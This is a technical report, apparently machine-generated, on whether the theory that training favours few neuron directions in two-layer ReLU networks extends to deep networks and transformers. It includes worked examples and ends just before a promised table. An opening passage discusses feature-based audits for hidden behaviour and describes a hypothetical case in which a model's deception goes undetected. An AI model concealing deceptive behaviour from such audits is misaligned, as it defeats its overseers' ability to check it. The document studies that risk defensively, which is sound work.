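# Whether the theory of few active neurons in two-layer networks carries over to deep networks and transformers

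## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between neurons until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most networks have far more neurons than the examples require, so many different settings of the weights fit equally well, and some learning theorists study which of these settings training tends to produce. The answer is fairly clear for wide networks with a single hidden layer. Under certain conditions, training tends to produce functions that a small number of neurons can represent. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) proved a result of this kind in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*. They illustrated it with a network of 1,000 neurons whose weights lined up along a few directions during training.

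One might argue that this theory extends to large language models. Training a two-layer network favours few neurons. Large models contain layers of the same form, and developers train them by similar methods, so training should favour few neurons there too. On this argument, each of those neurons, or each direction they single out, stands for one property of the input. The knowledge in a large model would therefore divide into a limited number of separable features, which a researcher could list given enough time.

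Several published arguments are close to this one. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), Jiang and colleagues (2024) explained the simple geometry of concepts in language models partly by the bias of gradient descent, the standard training method, toward certain solutions. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) starts from statistical bounds instead and treats sparse, interpretable features as necessary for robust generalization. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory but list the central step as an open problem. They ask whether deep networks minimize some measure of complexity, and whether the sparse features researchers find inside models would be the solution to that minimization.

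The question matters most to people who interpret models' internals and people who audit models for hidden behaviour. If the inference holds, an auditor can complete an audit by listing the model's features and checking each one, and the absence of a dangerous feature from the list is evidence that the model lacks it. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, sets out the strongest form of the conclusion, which is that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. The author doubts that listing and checking features is a good strategy if that hypothesis is false.

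If the inference fails, the list can be incomplete without any sign that it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that drives deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But features with harmless-looking descriptions had been contributing to the deception. A team could make this mistake more easily if a theorem seemed to guarantee a short list.

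### A small network in numbers

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The theorems mostly concern the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. Neuron 1 has input weights (2, −1) and neuron 2 has (−1, 1). Their values then enter the output with output weights 1 and −2, so the whole network is

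f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 2 · ReLU(−x₁ + x₂).

For the input (3, 1), neuron 1 gives 5 and neuron 2 gives ReLU(−2) = 0, so the output is 5. For the input (1, 3), neuron 1 gives 0 and neuron 2 gives 2, so the output is −4. A neuron fires on an input if its value is above zero. Theorists call this a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights, one on each side of the hidden neurons. Many networks also add a constant, called the bias, to each neuron's weighted sum.

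Suppose the network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and decides by the sign of its output. Let (3, 1) have the label +1 and (1, 3) the label −1. Multiplying each output by its label gives 5 and 4. The margin is the smallest of these products over the training examples, here 4, and it measures how clearly the network classifies its hardest example correctly.

Multiplying all six weights by 3 changes the outputs to 45 and −36. This raises the margin from 4 to 36 without changing any decision. To remove this effect, theorists divide the margin by a power of the overall size of the weights, and the result is called the normalized margin. In this example, the divisor is the sum of the squared weights, which rises from 12 to 108. The normalized margin stays at one third, since 4/12 and 36/108 are equal.

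The arithmetic is this simple because the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c, here c². Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first hidden layer. The power is called the order of the network, and it rises with depth.

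Weight decay, a routine part of training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, say to 99.99% of its value. A weight keeps its size only if updates from the training examples offset this shrinkage. In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding to the training objective a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights, which was 12 in the example.

"Few neurons" has to mean few distinct neuron directions, as one more change to the network shows. Suppose we replace neuron 1 with two neurons, one with input weights (2, −1) and output weight 0.5, the other with input weights (4, −2) and output weight 0.25. On the input (3, 1) they contribute 2.5 each, which again adds up to 5, and their sum matches the old neuron on every other input too. The network now has three active neurons (neurons with nonzero weights) but only two neuron directions. It still computes the same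 function, so a theorem about the learned function applies equally to both networks. A network of 1,000 active neurons can therefore be as simple as a network of five if we count distinct directions.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream. As Barez and colleagues write it, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of the outputs of all layers so far.

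Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer assigns the tokens in view positive weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average vectors derived from those tokens and adds the result to the stream. The weights depend on the text, which has no counterpart in the small network above.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the transformer's neurons and process each token separately. An MLP layer is a two-layer network whose output is a vector, so each neuron has an output vector instead of a single output weight. If the stream is (3, 1) and neuron 1 from the example has the output vector (0, 0.4), neuron 1 fires with value 5 and adds (0, 2). Neuron 2 stays at zero, so the stream becomes (3, 3). This close similarity to a two-layer network is the strongest support for the inference. However, the theorems concern a network that trains alone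 on fixed inputs, whereas an MLP layer's inputs shift throughout training as the layers below it change.

Normalization rescales the stream, usually just before it enters a layer. One common version divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 3) and (30, 30) both become (1, 1). For a single fixed input, this is little more than multiplication by a number, and Barez and colleagues follow the usual practice of omitting it from their equations. Omitting it is harder to justify when studying how training determines the weights, because margin, homogeneity and weight decay all concern the size of the weights, and normalization cancels some changes in size.

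### Four kinds of sparsity

The theorems and the work on interpretability both use the word "sparse", but the word refers to at least four different properties. Much of the inference's appeal comes from this coincidence of wording.

Neuron sparsity, theKind that the two-layer theorems concern, means that few distinct neuron directions are enough to represent the learned function over all inputs. Activation sparsity means that few neurons fire on any single input, even if many fire at some point across the data set. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, uses the word this way for both brains and artificial networks. Weight sparsity means that most connections have weight zero. Feature sparsity means that few of the possible features are present in any one input, as a paragraph touches on only a handful of many thousands of subjects. It is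 a property of the data and doesn't depend on training a network. When Simon and colleagues list sparsity among the core assumptions of interpretability, they mean that a given feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs. This is close to feature sparsity and doesn't specify how many neurons a network needs.

Two small ReLU networks, P and Q, show how much these can differ. Both receive the same four inputs, named after compass points. The last four columns give each neuron's value.

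| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | East (1, 0) | North (0, 1) | West (−1, 0) | South (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P4 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Q2 | (2, 0) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Q3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q4 | (0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

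Network P has activation sparsity because one neuron in four fires on each input. It lacks neuron sparsity because its neurons have four different directions and, in general, none is redundant. In network Q, every neuron fires on every input, so there is no activation sparsity. But Q2 is Q1 doubled and Q4 is Q3 doubled, so two neurons could replace all four, which means Q has neuron sparsity. Q could have a thousand neurons and still have only two directions, with every neuron firing on every input.

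Weight sparsity is also a separate property. Half the input weights in the table are zero, but rotating the inputs and the weight vectors together by 45 degrees makes them all nonzero without changing any neuron's values. If each compass point counts as a feature, P and Q both have feature sparsity, because each input contains exactly one feature.

### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the values its units take on a given input). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word also applied to single neurons, nodes in a circuit, and entries in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set, which is its dictionary. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic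 Interpretability for AI Safety*, give two definitions of features. The first is the units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. The second is the things to which a network would ideally give a neuron each if it had enough neurons. The second definition assumes a link between neurons and features, so anyone who adopts it cannot treat that link as a finding.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, as P1 responds only to east. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 1) and no bias would fire on both east and north, so it would be polysemantic if east stood for French text and north for the colour red. The number of neurons a network uses does not determine whether they are monosemantic. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) measured both properties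 in networks with 4,096 hidden neurons. About 3,880 neurons carried nearly all the output with ReLU, compared with about 430 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Yet among the neurons specialized to one cluster of the data, 66% were monosemantic with ReLU and 46% with GELU.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles to one another. The compass inputs are an example, with four features in two dimensions and east directly opposite west. Network P recovers each feature perfectly when only one is present, but if east and west occur together, they add up to (0, 0) and no neuron fires. Superposition therefore depends on feature sparsity, which Bereska and Gavves list among the assumptions of its best-known toy model.

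P also shows why superposition and polysemantic neurons need separate names. All four of P's neurons are monosemantic, but the two numbers they take as input represent four features in superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defends this distinction at length.

This report starts with the exact statement of the two-layer theorem. It then considers finite width and greater depth, followed by what weight decay favours in a deep network and whether that quantity still counts neurons. Next it covers residual connections, biases, smooth activation functions, normalization, attention, the optimizer and the length of training, each of which puts some condition of the proof in doubt. The theory's predictions could still be right where the proof does not apply, so the report then examines counts of neurons in trained models. It ends with the theory's account of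 polysemantic neurons and particular claims about features in large models.

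## State what the two-layer theorem proves

The claim that training favours few neurons rests on three results. First, an algebraic identity turns the penalty on squared weights into an L1 penalty, which is a sum of absolute values. Second, Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions training a very wide network minimizes this L1 penalty even without weight decay. Third, a counting argument shows that a limited number of neurons can reach the minimum. The counting argument is the weakest step for anyone interested in features, because it proves that a sparse solution exists, not that training finds it.

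### From squared weights to an L1 penalty

A ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a adds a · ReLU(w · x) to the network's output. Multiplying w by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves this contribution unchanged, because ReLU(cz) equals c · ReLU(z). As Ongie and Parhi (2026) point out in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, infinitely many weight settings, some of them arbitrarily large, therefore give the same function, so the size of the weights alone is a poor measure of the function's complexity. A better measure is the smallest penalty with which the network can represent the function, which they call its representation cost.

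For a single neuron this cost is easy to work out. After the rescaling, half the sum of squared weights is

½ (a²/c² + c²|w|²),

where |w| is the length of w. The two terms in the bracket have the same product, a²|w|², whatever c is. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens at c² = |a|/|w|. The minimum is therefore

min over c of ½ (a²/c² + c²|w|²) = |a| |w|.

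In the small network of the previous section, neuron 1 has input weights (2, −1) and output weight 1, so half its sum of squares is 3. If we multiply the input weights by 0.67 and divide the output weight by the same factor, both have size 1.50 and half the sum of squares falls to √5, or 2.24. Neuron 2 has input weights (−1, 1) and output weight −2, and equalizing their sizes lowers half its sum of squares from 3 to 2.83. The network's total sum of squared weights drops from 12 to about 10.1, and its output stays the same on every input.

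Weight decay therefore pushes each neuron toward this balance between input and output weights. Once the neurons are balanced, the penalty equals the sum of |a||w| over all neurons. We can also move the length of each w into its output weight a, so that every w has length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the |a|. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, build on this equivalence, which they credit to Neyshabur and colleagues (2014).

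The change from squares to absolute values matters because only the squared penalty falls when an output weight is spread over more neurons. Suppose k identical neurons split an output weight of 1 equally. The squares of their output weights add up to 1/k, so a penalty on those squares alone would be smallest when the weight is spread over as many neurons as possible. The absolute values add up to 1 however many neurons there are.

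Merging two neurons that point in different directions often lowers the L1 penalty. Take two neurons with output weight 1 and input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) that fire on exactly the same training examples. A single neuron with output weight 1 and input weights (1, 1) gives the same total output on those examples. The penalty is 2 for the pair and √2, or about 1.41, for the merged neuron. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, use a merging step of this kind to limit the number of neurons in an optimal network. If the two neurons fire on different examples, the merged neuron no longer reproduces their total output, so they can't be merged this way.

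### The variation norm

In a network of unlimited width, the sum over neurons becomes an integral over directions. Let θ be a vector of length 1 that holds a neuron's input weights and its bias, and let ν describe how much output weight, positive or negative, the network places on each θ. The function is then

f(x) = ∫ ReLU(θ · (x, 1)) dν(θ),

where (x, 1) is the input with a 1 appended to multiply the bias. Many different ν can give the same f. The variation norm of f is the smallest total weight, ∫ d|ν|(θ), among all of them.

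A network with finitely many neurons corresponds to a ν made of isolated spikes, called atoms. The two-neuron example has atoms of weight 2.24 and −2.83, so its variation norm is at most 5.06. Chizat and Bach use a slightly different definition that treats a neuron's input and output weights as one vector. They show that the two versions differ by a factor of exactly 2 and that neurons are always balanced at the minimum, so minimizing squared weights selects the same functions as minimizing the variation norm. Both versions count the bias as one of the weights, which affects sparsity.

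Squaring the weight on each direction before integrating gives a different norm, the kernel norm, which belongs to the older family of kernel methods. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) compares it with the variation norm. Functions with a finite kernel norm combine infinitely many neurons, and with d inputs they must be at least d/2 times differentiable. A single ReLU neuron has a finite variation norm, but its sharp bend makes its kernel norm infinite in high dimension.

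### What Chizat and Bach proved

Chizat and Bach consider a network trained without weight decay to sort n training examples into two classes. Its loss function, such as the logistic loss, approaches zero as the margins grow but never reaches it. Once the network classifies every example correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the weights, so they grow without limit. The proportions between the weights may still settle, however. The theorem is about those proportions, specifically the share of the total squared weight that lies in each direction.

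Their Theorem 3 describes gradient flow, the idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under the conditions in the table, the limiting distribution of neurons gives the largest possible margin among all functions with a variation norm of at most 1. Equivalently, up to scale, training selects the function with the smallest variation norm among those with a margin of at least 1 on every example. This conclusion does not involve the number of neurons.

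| Condition | What it requires | Does a ReLU network with a finite training set meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite width | The number of neurons goes to infinity, and the output is their average | Only as an idealization |
| Homogeneity of order 2 | Multiplying a neuron's weights by c multiplies its output by c² | Yes |
| Balance of signs | Every possible neuron has a counterpart with the opposite output | Yes |
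| Spread-out start | The initial neurons cover all directions | Yes, in the limit, if the initial weights are Gaussian |
| Exponential tail | The loss falls exponentially as the margin grows | Yes for logistic loss, no for squared error |
| Flexibility | Some combination of neurons fits any labels on the training inputs | Yes, if all inputs differ |
| Smoothness | The neuron's output has a gradient that changes continuously, at a limited rate, with its weights | No |
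| Convergence | The proportions between neurons settle, and so does the relative influence of the training examples | Unproved |

The proof compares how fast neurons pointing in different directions grow. Throughout training, the examples with the smallest margins influence the updates most. A direction θ has a score J(θ), which measures how much a neuron pointing that way helps on the training examples, weighted by their current influence. The squared size of a neuron grows at a percentage rate proportional to its direction's score. If the scores settle, the directions with the highest score outgrow all others, whose share of the total shrinks to zero. Influence also concentrates on the examples with the smallest margin. These two results are the conditions for an optimum, and because the problem is convex in ν, any distribution that meets them is a global optimum.

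This mechanism explains why the initial neurons must cover all directions. Growth is multiplicative, so the best directions can dominate only if some neurons already point that way or turn toward them. Neurons turn toward nearby directions with higher scores, but they may stop at a local maximum before reaching the best direction. Covering all directions at the start guarantees that some neurons are always close to the best directions. Neurons that all start in the same place stay together, usually at a poor solution.

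It also shows that the number of surviving directions depends on the shape of J. If J has a few isolated peaks, a few directions survive. But if J is flat along its top, neurons can remain spread over the whole flat region without violating the theorem.

Chizat and Bach list the convergence assumption as an open question. They also show that finite-width networks approach the optimal margin as width and training time both go to infinity, in either order. They give no rate, and the finite-width error estimates they mention grow exponentially with training time. For a network of fixed finite width, the general results guarantee only convergence to a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal.

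### The gap for ReLU

Plain ReLU fails the smoothness condition because its gradient jumps wherever w · x crosses zero. A network of squared ReLU neurons with fixed output signs meets every structural condition of Theorem 3.

Chizat and Bach address ReLU separately in Theorem 5 by replacing the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs. Only a negligible fraction of the inputs then lies on any neuron's kink, and averaging over the rest smooths out the jumps. The distribution must have a bounded density and lie within a bounded region, and there must be a gap between the two classes. The neurons must start with balanced input and output weights, which keeps the input weights from vanishing during training.

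Theorem 5 also assumes convergence, but in a stronger form. The gradients of the scores must converge uniformly, and their limit must satisfy a technical geometric property. Chizat and Bach call this assumption "arguably too strong" and say they state the theorem to point to open questions. The assumption can fail if the influence ends up on a finite number of inputs, because the limiting score then has kinks.

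Neither theorem therefore covers an ordinary ReLU network trained on a finite data set. Theorem 3 allows finite data but not ReLU, and Theorem 5 allows ReLU only when the data set is infinite. The gap may well be technical, since ReLU networks behaved as predicted in the paper's experiments. But the usual argument for few neurons relies on counting the training examples, which can't be done in the setting of Theorem 5.

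### Training both layers or only the last

If only the output weights train and the input weights keep their random initial values, the network is a linear model with fixed features, and gradient descent selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights. At infinite width, this solution has the largest margin for the kernel norm and uses infinitely many neurons rather than a few. Neuron sparsity therefore requires neurons that can change direction, and doesn't follow from the architecture or the loss alone.

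Chizat and Bach compared training both layers with training only the output layer, using ReLU networks of 1,000 neurons. They placed small discs of data points on a square grid and gave each disc one of two labels at random. With two inputs, training both layers produced a class boundary made of straight segments, while training only the output layer produced a smooth curve. They attribute the straight segments to the preference for sparse solutions, but they report only margins and test errors, not the number of directions in use.

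In the larger experiments the grid had nine discs, and the remaining inputs were noise. Over 20 runs, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only one. A possible reason is that the theory's error bound depends on the ratio of the spread of the inputs to the gap between the classes. When only two of 15 inputs matter, the exponent on this ratio is just above 2.5 for the variation norm. For the kernel norm it is just above 9, as if all 15 inputs mattered.

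Chizat and Bach trained both layers, but when they started from very large weights and used a small step size, the network first approached the solution of a kernel method. It only later moved to the solution with the smallest variation norm.

Bach and Chizat looked more directly at where neurons point. They trained networks of 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with two inputs and four neurons. At widths of 100 and 1,000, all the learned neurons converged to the teacher's neurons. The network of five sometimes failed, even though four neurons would have been enough. In a harder version, with 100 inputs and ten teacher neurons, training succeeded more often as the width increased.

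The extra neurons therefore helped training find the right directions but did not leave extra directions in the trained network. This is good evidence for neuron sparsity in favourable conditions. However, the experiment used squared error and a fresh supply of data, so it illustrates a related theorem about global convergence, not Theorem 3. The target was also chosen to be a small ReLU network, and there is no guarantee that natural data have such a target.

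### Why about n neurons are enough

Suppose a network with K neuron directions fits n training examples with the lowest possible L1 penalty, and K is larger than n. Each neuron, scaled so that its input weights and bias together have length 1, outputs one value for each training input, which gives K lists of n numbers. Because K exceeds n, we can change the output weights without changing the network's output on any training example.

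The L1 penalty varies linearly with a change of this kind as long as no output weight changes sign. The penalty can't fall, because the network was already optimal, and it can't rise, because the opposite change would then lower it. It therefore stays constant. Once the change brings an output weight to zero, that neuron can be removed without affecting the training outputs or the penalty. Repeating this step leaves at most n neurons.

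The exact number of neurons depends on the set-up. Savarese and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and colleagues (2007) that gives n neuron directions and at most n + 1 units. Parhi and Nowak (2021) prove in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* that n − (d + 1) neurons are enough for data with d inputs if the network also has an unpenalized linear term. If the linear term is penalized too, the bound is n. For 256 examples with 15 inputs, one of the settings in Chizat and Bach's experiments, 240 neurons and an unpenalized linear term would be enough to fit the data exactly with the smallest possible penalty.

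"Few" therefore means few compared with an infinite number. The bound grows with the size of the training set, so it isn't useful once the examples outnumber the neurons, as they do for a language model. The real number of active neurons can be far lower if the data have a simple structure, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

Bach and Chizat remark that the atoms of the optimal solution "can be seen as features learned by the algorithm". This is the closest the theory comes to the argument about large models. These features are directions in the input space of a single hidden layer. The proof does not show that such a direction corresponds to a property a person would recognize, or that it responds to only one such property.

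Each step of the removal argument preserves the network's outputs on the training examples but can change them on any other input. The large network, the reduced one and all the networks in between therefore have the same objective value but may compute different functions. A sparse optimum always exists, but it may be one of many, and the others may use far more directions.

### Directions and not units

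As the previous section showed, splitting a neuron need not change the function. It need not change the weight penalty either. Take a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, and replace it with k copies, each with both sets of weights divided by √k. Each copy contributes 1/k of the original output, so together they compute the same function. Each copy also has 1/k of the original squared weight, so the total cost is

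k · ½ (a²/k + |w|²/k) = ½ (a² + |w|²),

which is exactly what it was before. With k = 100, every weight is a tenth of its former size, and neither the training loss nor weight decay gives any reason to merge the copies.

The theory therefore does not predict how many neurons are active, so finding thousands of active neurons in a trained layer does not refute the theorem. Testing it would require counting how many different directions those neurons point in.

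### When the sparse solution is the only one

When the input is one-dimensional, theorists know exactly when the sparse solution is unique. Each ReLU neuron adds one kink to the function, at the point where wx + b is zero, and the slope changes there by |a||w|. Neurons with a kink at the same point act as one, so the function needs as many neurons as it has kinks, apart from any linear term.

Savarese and colleagues worked out the cost when weight decay applies to the weights but not to the biases. It is

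max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The first term adds up all changes in slope, and the second involves only the slopes at the far left and far right. Neither term depends on where the slope changes or whether it changes suddenly or gradually.

To see what this means for sparsity, suppose the network has to pass through the points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The left two points lie on the line y = 0 and the right two on y = x. Any solution that follows these lines up to x = −1 and from x = 1 onward, with a slope that never decreases in between, has a total slope change of 1. This is the lowest possible, since the slope must be 0 somewhere on the left and 1 somewhere on the right. The table compares three such solutions. Its last column gives the penalty when weight decay also applies to the biases.

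| Function between −1 and 1 | Kinks | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalized biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bend at 0, which is ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Parabola (x + 1)²/4 | Continuous bend, infinitely many neurons | 1 | 1.15 |

With free biases, all three are optimal, although one needs a single neuron and another needs infinitely many. There are also optimal solutions with any number of kinks in between. Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020) described the full set of solutions to this problem in *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* and found that data with several solutions are much more common than data with only one.

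Trained networks behave the same way. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with a network of 20 neurons and another of 100, using a very small penalty. Both reached the optimal cost of 4.35, but they learned different functions, and in places the slope changed gradually instead of abruptly.

The last column comes from a formula by Boursier and Flammarion. If the penalty includes the bias, a neuron costs |a|√(w² + b²) instead of |a||w|. For a kink at position x, this equals the change in slope times √(1 + x²). If the network also has a free linear term, the cost of a function is therefore

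∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

The three functions in the table have the same total bend, and the average position of the bend is 0 for each. But the factor √(1 + x²) curves upward, so spreading the bend to both sides of its average position gives a larger penalty than keeping it in one place, and the single kink now has the smallest penalty.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that the optimal solution under this penalty is always unique and has at most n − 1 kinks. They also trained networks of 200 neurons on a small data set. With a penalty on the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without the bias penalty, the neurons' kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. When the initial weights were small, both versions gave sparse results. They attribute this to gradient updates treating biases like any other weight, which can make training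 favour small biases even if the penalty leaves them out.

How strongly the penalty favours the sparse solution depends on where the data lie. If we move the four points in the example ten units to the right, the penalty is 10.0499 for the single kink and 10.0504 for the pair of kinks. The sparse solution is still the only optimum, but its advantage shrinks to about 0.005%, which would have very little effect on a real training run.

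Even when the minimum-norm solution is unique, it need not be the sparsest. Boursier and Flammarion proved that it is the sparsest if the data contain no run of six or more points along which the slope keeps rising or keeps falling. With 35 random points in such a run, the minimum-norm solution was rarely among the sparsest, and it seemed able to have close to 34 kinks when 17 would be enough. For classification with a single input, they proved without this condition that the function with the largest margin always has the fewest possible kinks.

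For regression, gradient descent without weight decay doesn't always minimize this quantity. Boursier and Flammarion cite a proof by Chistikov and colleagues (2023) that in some cases it leads to the sparsest solution instead.

Much less is known for data with several inputs, which includes every case of practical interest. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extends the cost formula of Savarese and colleagues to any number of inputs, again with free biases. The formula does not identify the functions that minimize the cost, and Boursier and Flammarion expect identifying them to be very hard. Their uniqueness result has no counterpart for several inputs yet, so the bound of about n neurons guarantees that a sparse optimum exists, but there may be many other optima.

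## Check what survives at finite width and greater depth

Unlike Chizat and Bach's theorem, another line of results covers ReLU networks of any width and depth, trained on a finite data set. However, these results don't guarantee that training ends at an optimum. The argument that few neurons are active starts from an optimum, so it doesn't carry over automatically.

### The guarantee for any width and depth

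Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study homogeneous networks of any order M. They assume that the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does, and that at some point in training it is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly. They need no condition on the width or the initial weights.

Let θ be the vector of all weights, and let q_i(θ) be the network's output on example i times its label. The problem is then to

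minimize ½|θ|² subject to q_i(θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is the same as maximizing the normalized margin. We can rescale any weights that classify all examples correctly until the smallest q_i is exactly 1, and the weights with the largest normalized margin then have the smallest norm.

Lyu and Li proved that under gradient flow the weights grow without limit and every direction they settle toward is that of a KKT point. A KKT point of this problem meets the constraints and satisfies

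θ = Σ λ_i ∇q_i(θ), with λ_i ≥ 0, and λ_i = 0 unless q_i(θ) = 1.

The weight vector is thus a sum of contributions from the examples with the smallest margin. Every optimum satisfies this equation, but other points can too, just as a function's slope is zero at maxima and saddle points as well as at minima. Lyu and Li call this result "perhaps the best we can hope for" without further assumptions.

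Their proof left open whether the direction converges. For some smooth homogeneous functions, it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from common layers, including ReLU, convolutional and max-pooling layers. They showed that the direction travels only a finite distance, so it must converge. Chizat and Bach assumed convergence, but this proof doesn't justify that assumption because it doesn't cover infinite width.

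For ReLU networks, both results concern gradient flow. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) extends the KKT result to training in discrete steps, provided the normalized margin stays above zero in the limit. More recent work on other optimizers, such as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), still states its guarantees in terms of KKT conditions.

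### Why the margin grows

Take the exponential loss, which is the sum of e^(−q_i) over the n training examples. Lyu and Li define a smoothed version of the normalized margin:

smoothed margin = log(1/loss) / |θ|^M.

The numerator of the smoothed margin is at most log n below the true margin, so the difference between the smoothed and normalized margins vanishes as the weights grow. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the normalized margin is 0.333 and the smoothed margin is 0.307. After we multiply the weights by 3, the two agree to five decimal places.

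To see why the smoothed margin can't fall, split the motion of θ into growth of its length ρ and turning of its direction u = θ/ρ. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to its squared speed:

−d(loss)/dt = (dρ/dt)² + ρ² |du/dt|².

Homogeneity determines how fast the length grows, because increasing all weights by a small percentage raises each q_i by M times that percentage. This gives

ρ · dρ/dt = M Σ q_i e^(−q_i) ≥ M · loss · log(1/loss).

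The inequality holds because every q_i is at least log(1/loss). Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives

d/dt log(smoothed margin) ≥ M |du/dt|² / (d log ρ/dt).

The right-hand side is never negative, and is positive whenever the direction turns. Since the margin has an upper limit, the direction must at times barely turn relative to the growth of the weights. At those times the update is nearly parallel to θ. The update is a sum of the gradients ∇q_i, dominated by the examples with the smallest margins, so θ nearly satisfies the KKT equation.

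This argument never refers to neurons. It works for any homogeneous function that is regular enough, so it can't produce neuron sparsity by itself.

### Margins in parameter space and in function space

The problem above measures the margin relative to the size of the parameters, while Chizat and Bach's theorem uses the size of the function, given by the variation norm. Vardi calls these margin maximization in parameter space and in function space. For a two-layer ReLU network with enough neurons, both problems have the same global solutions, as the previous section showed.

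In general, the preferred function depends on the architecture, even among networks that can represent exactly the same functions. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, describe an example from earlier work on linear networks, which have no activation function and compute a single weighted sum β · x. Minimizing the squared weights of a fully connected two-layer network minimizes the length of β. In a diagonal network, where each input has its own path to the output, it minimizes the sum of the absolute values of β's entries. Suppose β = (3, 4) and β = (0, 6) both fit the data. Of these two, minimizing the squared weights selects (3, 4) in the fully connected network, because its length is 5 rather than 6, and the sparse solution (0, 6) in the diagonal network, because its absolute values sum to 6 rather than 7.

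Meeting the first-order condition is enough for a global optimum in the variation-norm problem. The parameter problem is not convex, so a network can meet the condition and still be stuck at weights far from optimal.

### One neuron where two would be better

Vardi and colleagues give an example with two hidden ReLU neurons and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose neuron 1 initially fires on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while neuron 2 fires on neither. A ReLU neuron that fires on no training example receives no updates, so neuron 2 never changes and the network must fit both inputs using neuron 1 alone.

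The first coordinates of the inputs pull neuron 1 in opposite directions, so it ends up pointing along (0, 1). Each input has a component of only ¼ in that direction, so the neuron needs large weights to reach a margin of 1. At the KKT point it has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, so its squared weights sum to 8. Two neurons, one pointing along each input, reach the same margin with a sum of about 3.88, the minimum.

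The KKT point is not even a local optimum. Neuron 2 keeps its initial weights while neuron 1 grows, so neuron 2's share of the total falls to zero and its weights at the KKT point are zero. Changing neuron 1's input weights to (0.05, 1.8) and giving neuron 2 input weights (−0.447, 0) and output weight 0.447 keeps both outputs at 1 and lowers the sum of squares to 7.64. Smaller changes of this kind also lower the sum. The KKT equation does not reflect this improvement because a neuron contributes the product of its input and output weights, and near zero this is a product of two small numbers, which has no first-order effect.

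With Gaussian initial weights, this start has a probability of about 0.6%. As the inputs get closer to pointing in opposite directions, the KKT point can become arbitrarily many times worse than the optimum, but such a start also becomes rarer. One way width helps is that some neuron in a wide network will almost certainly start out firing on just one of the inputs.

### Which networks reach an optimum

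Vardi and colleagues worked out when the KKT point that gradient flow reaches must be an optimum. In the table, "not even local" means they found a case where that point is not even a local optimum.

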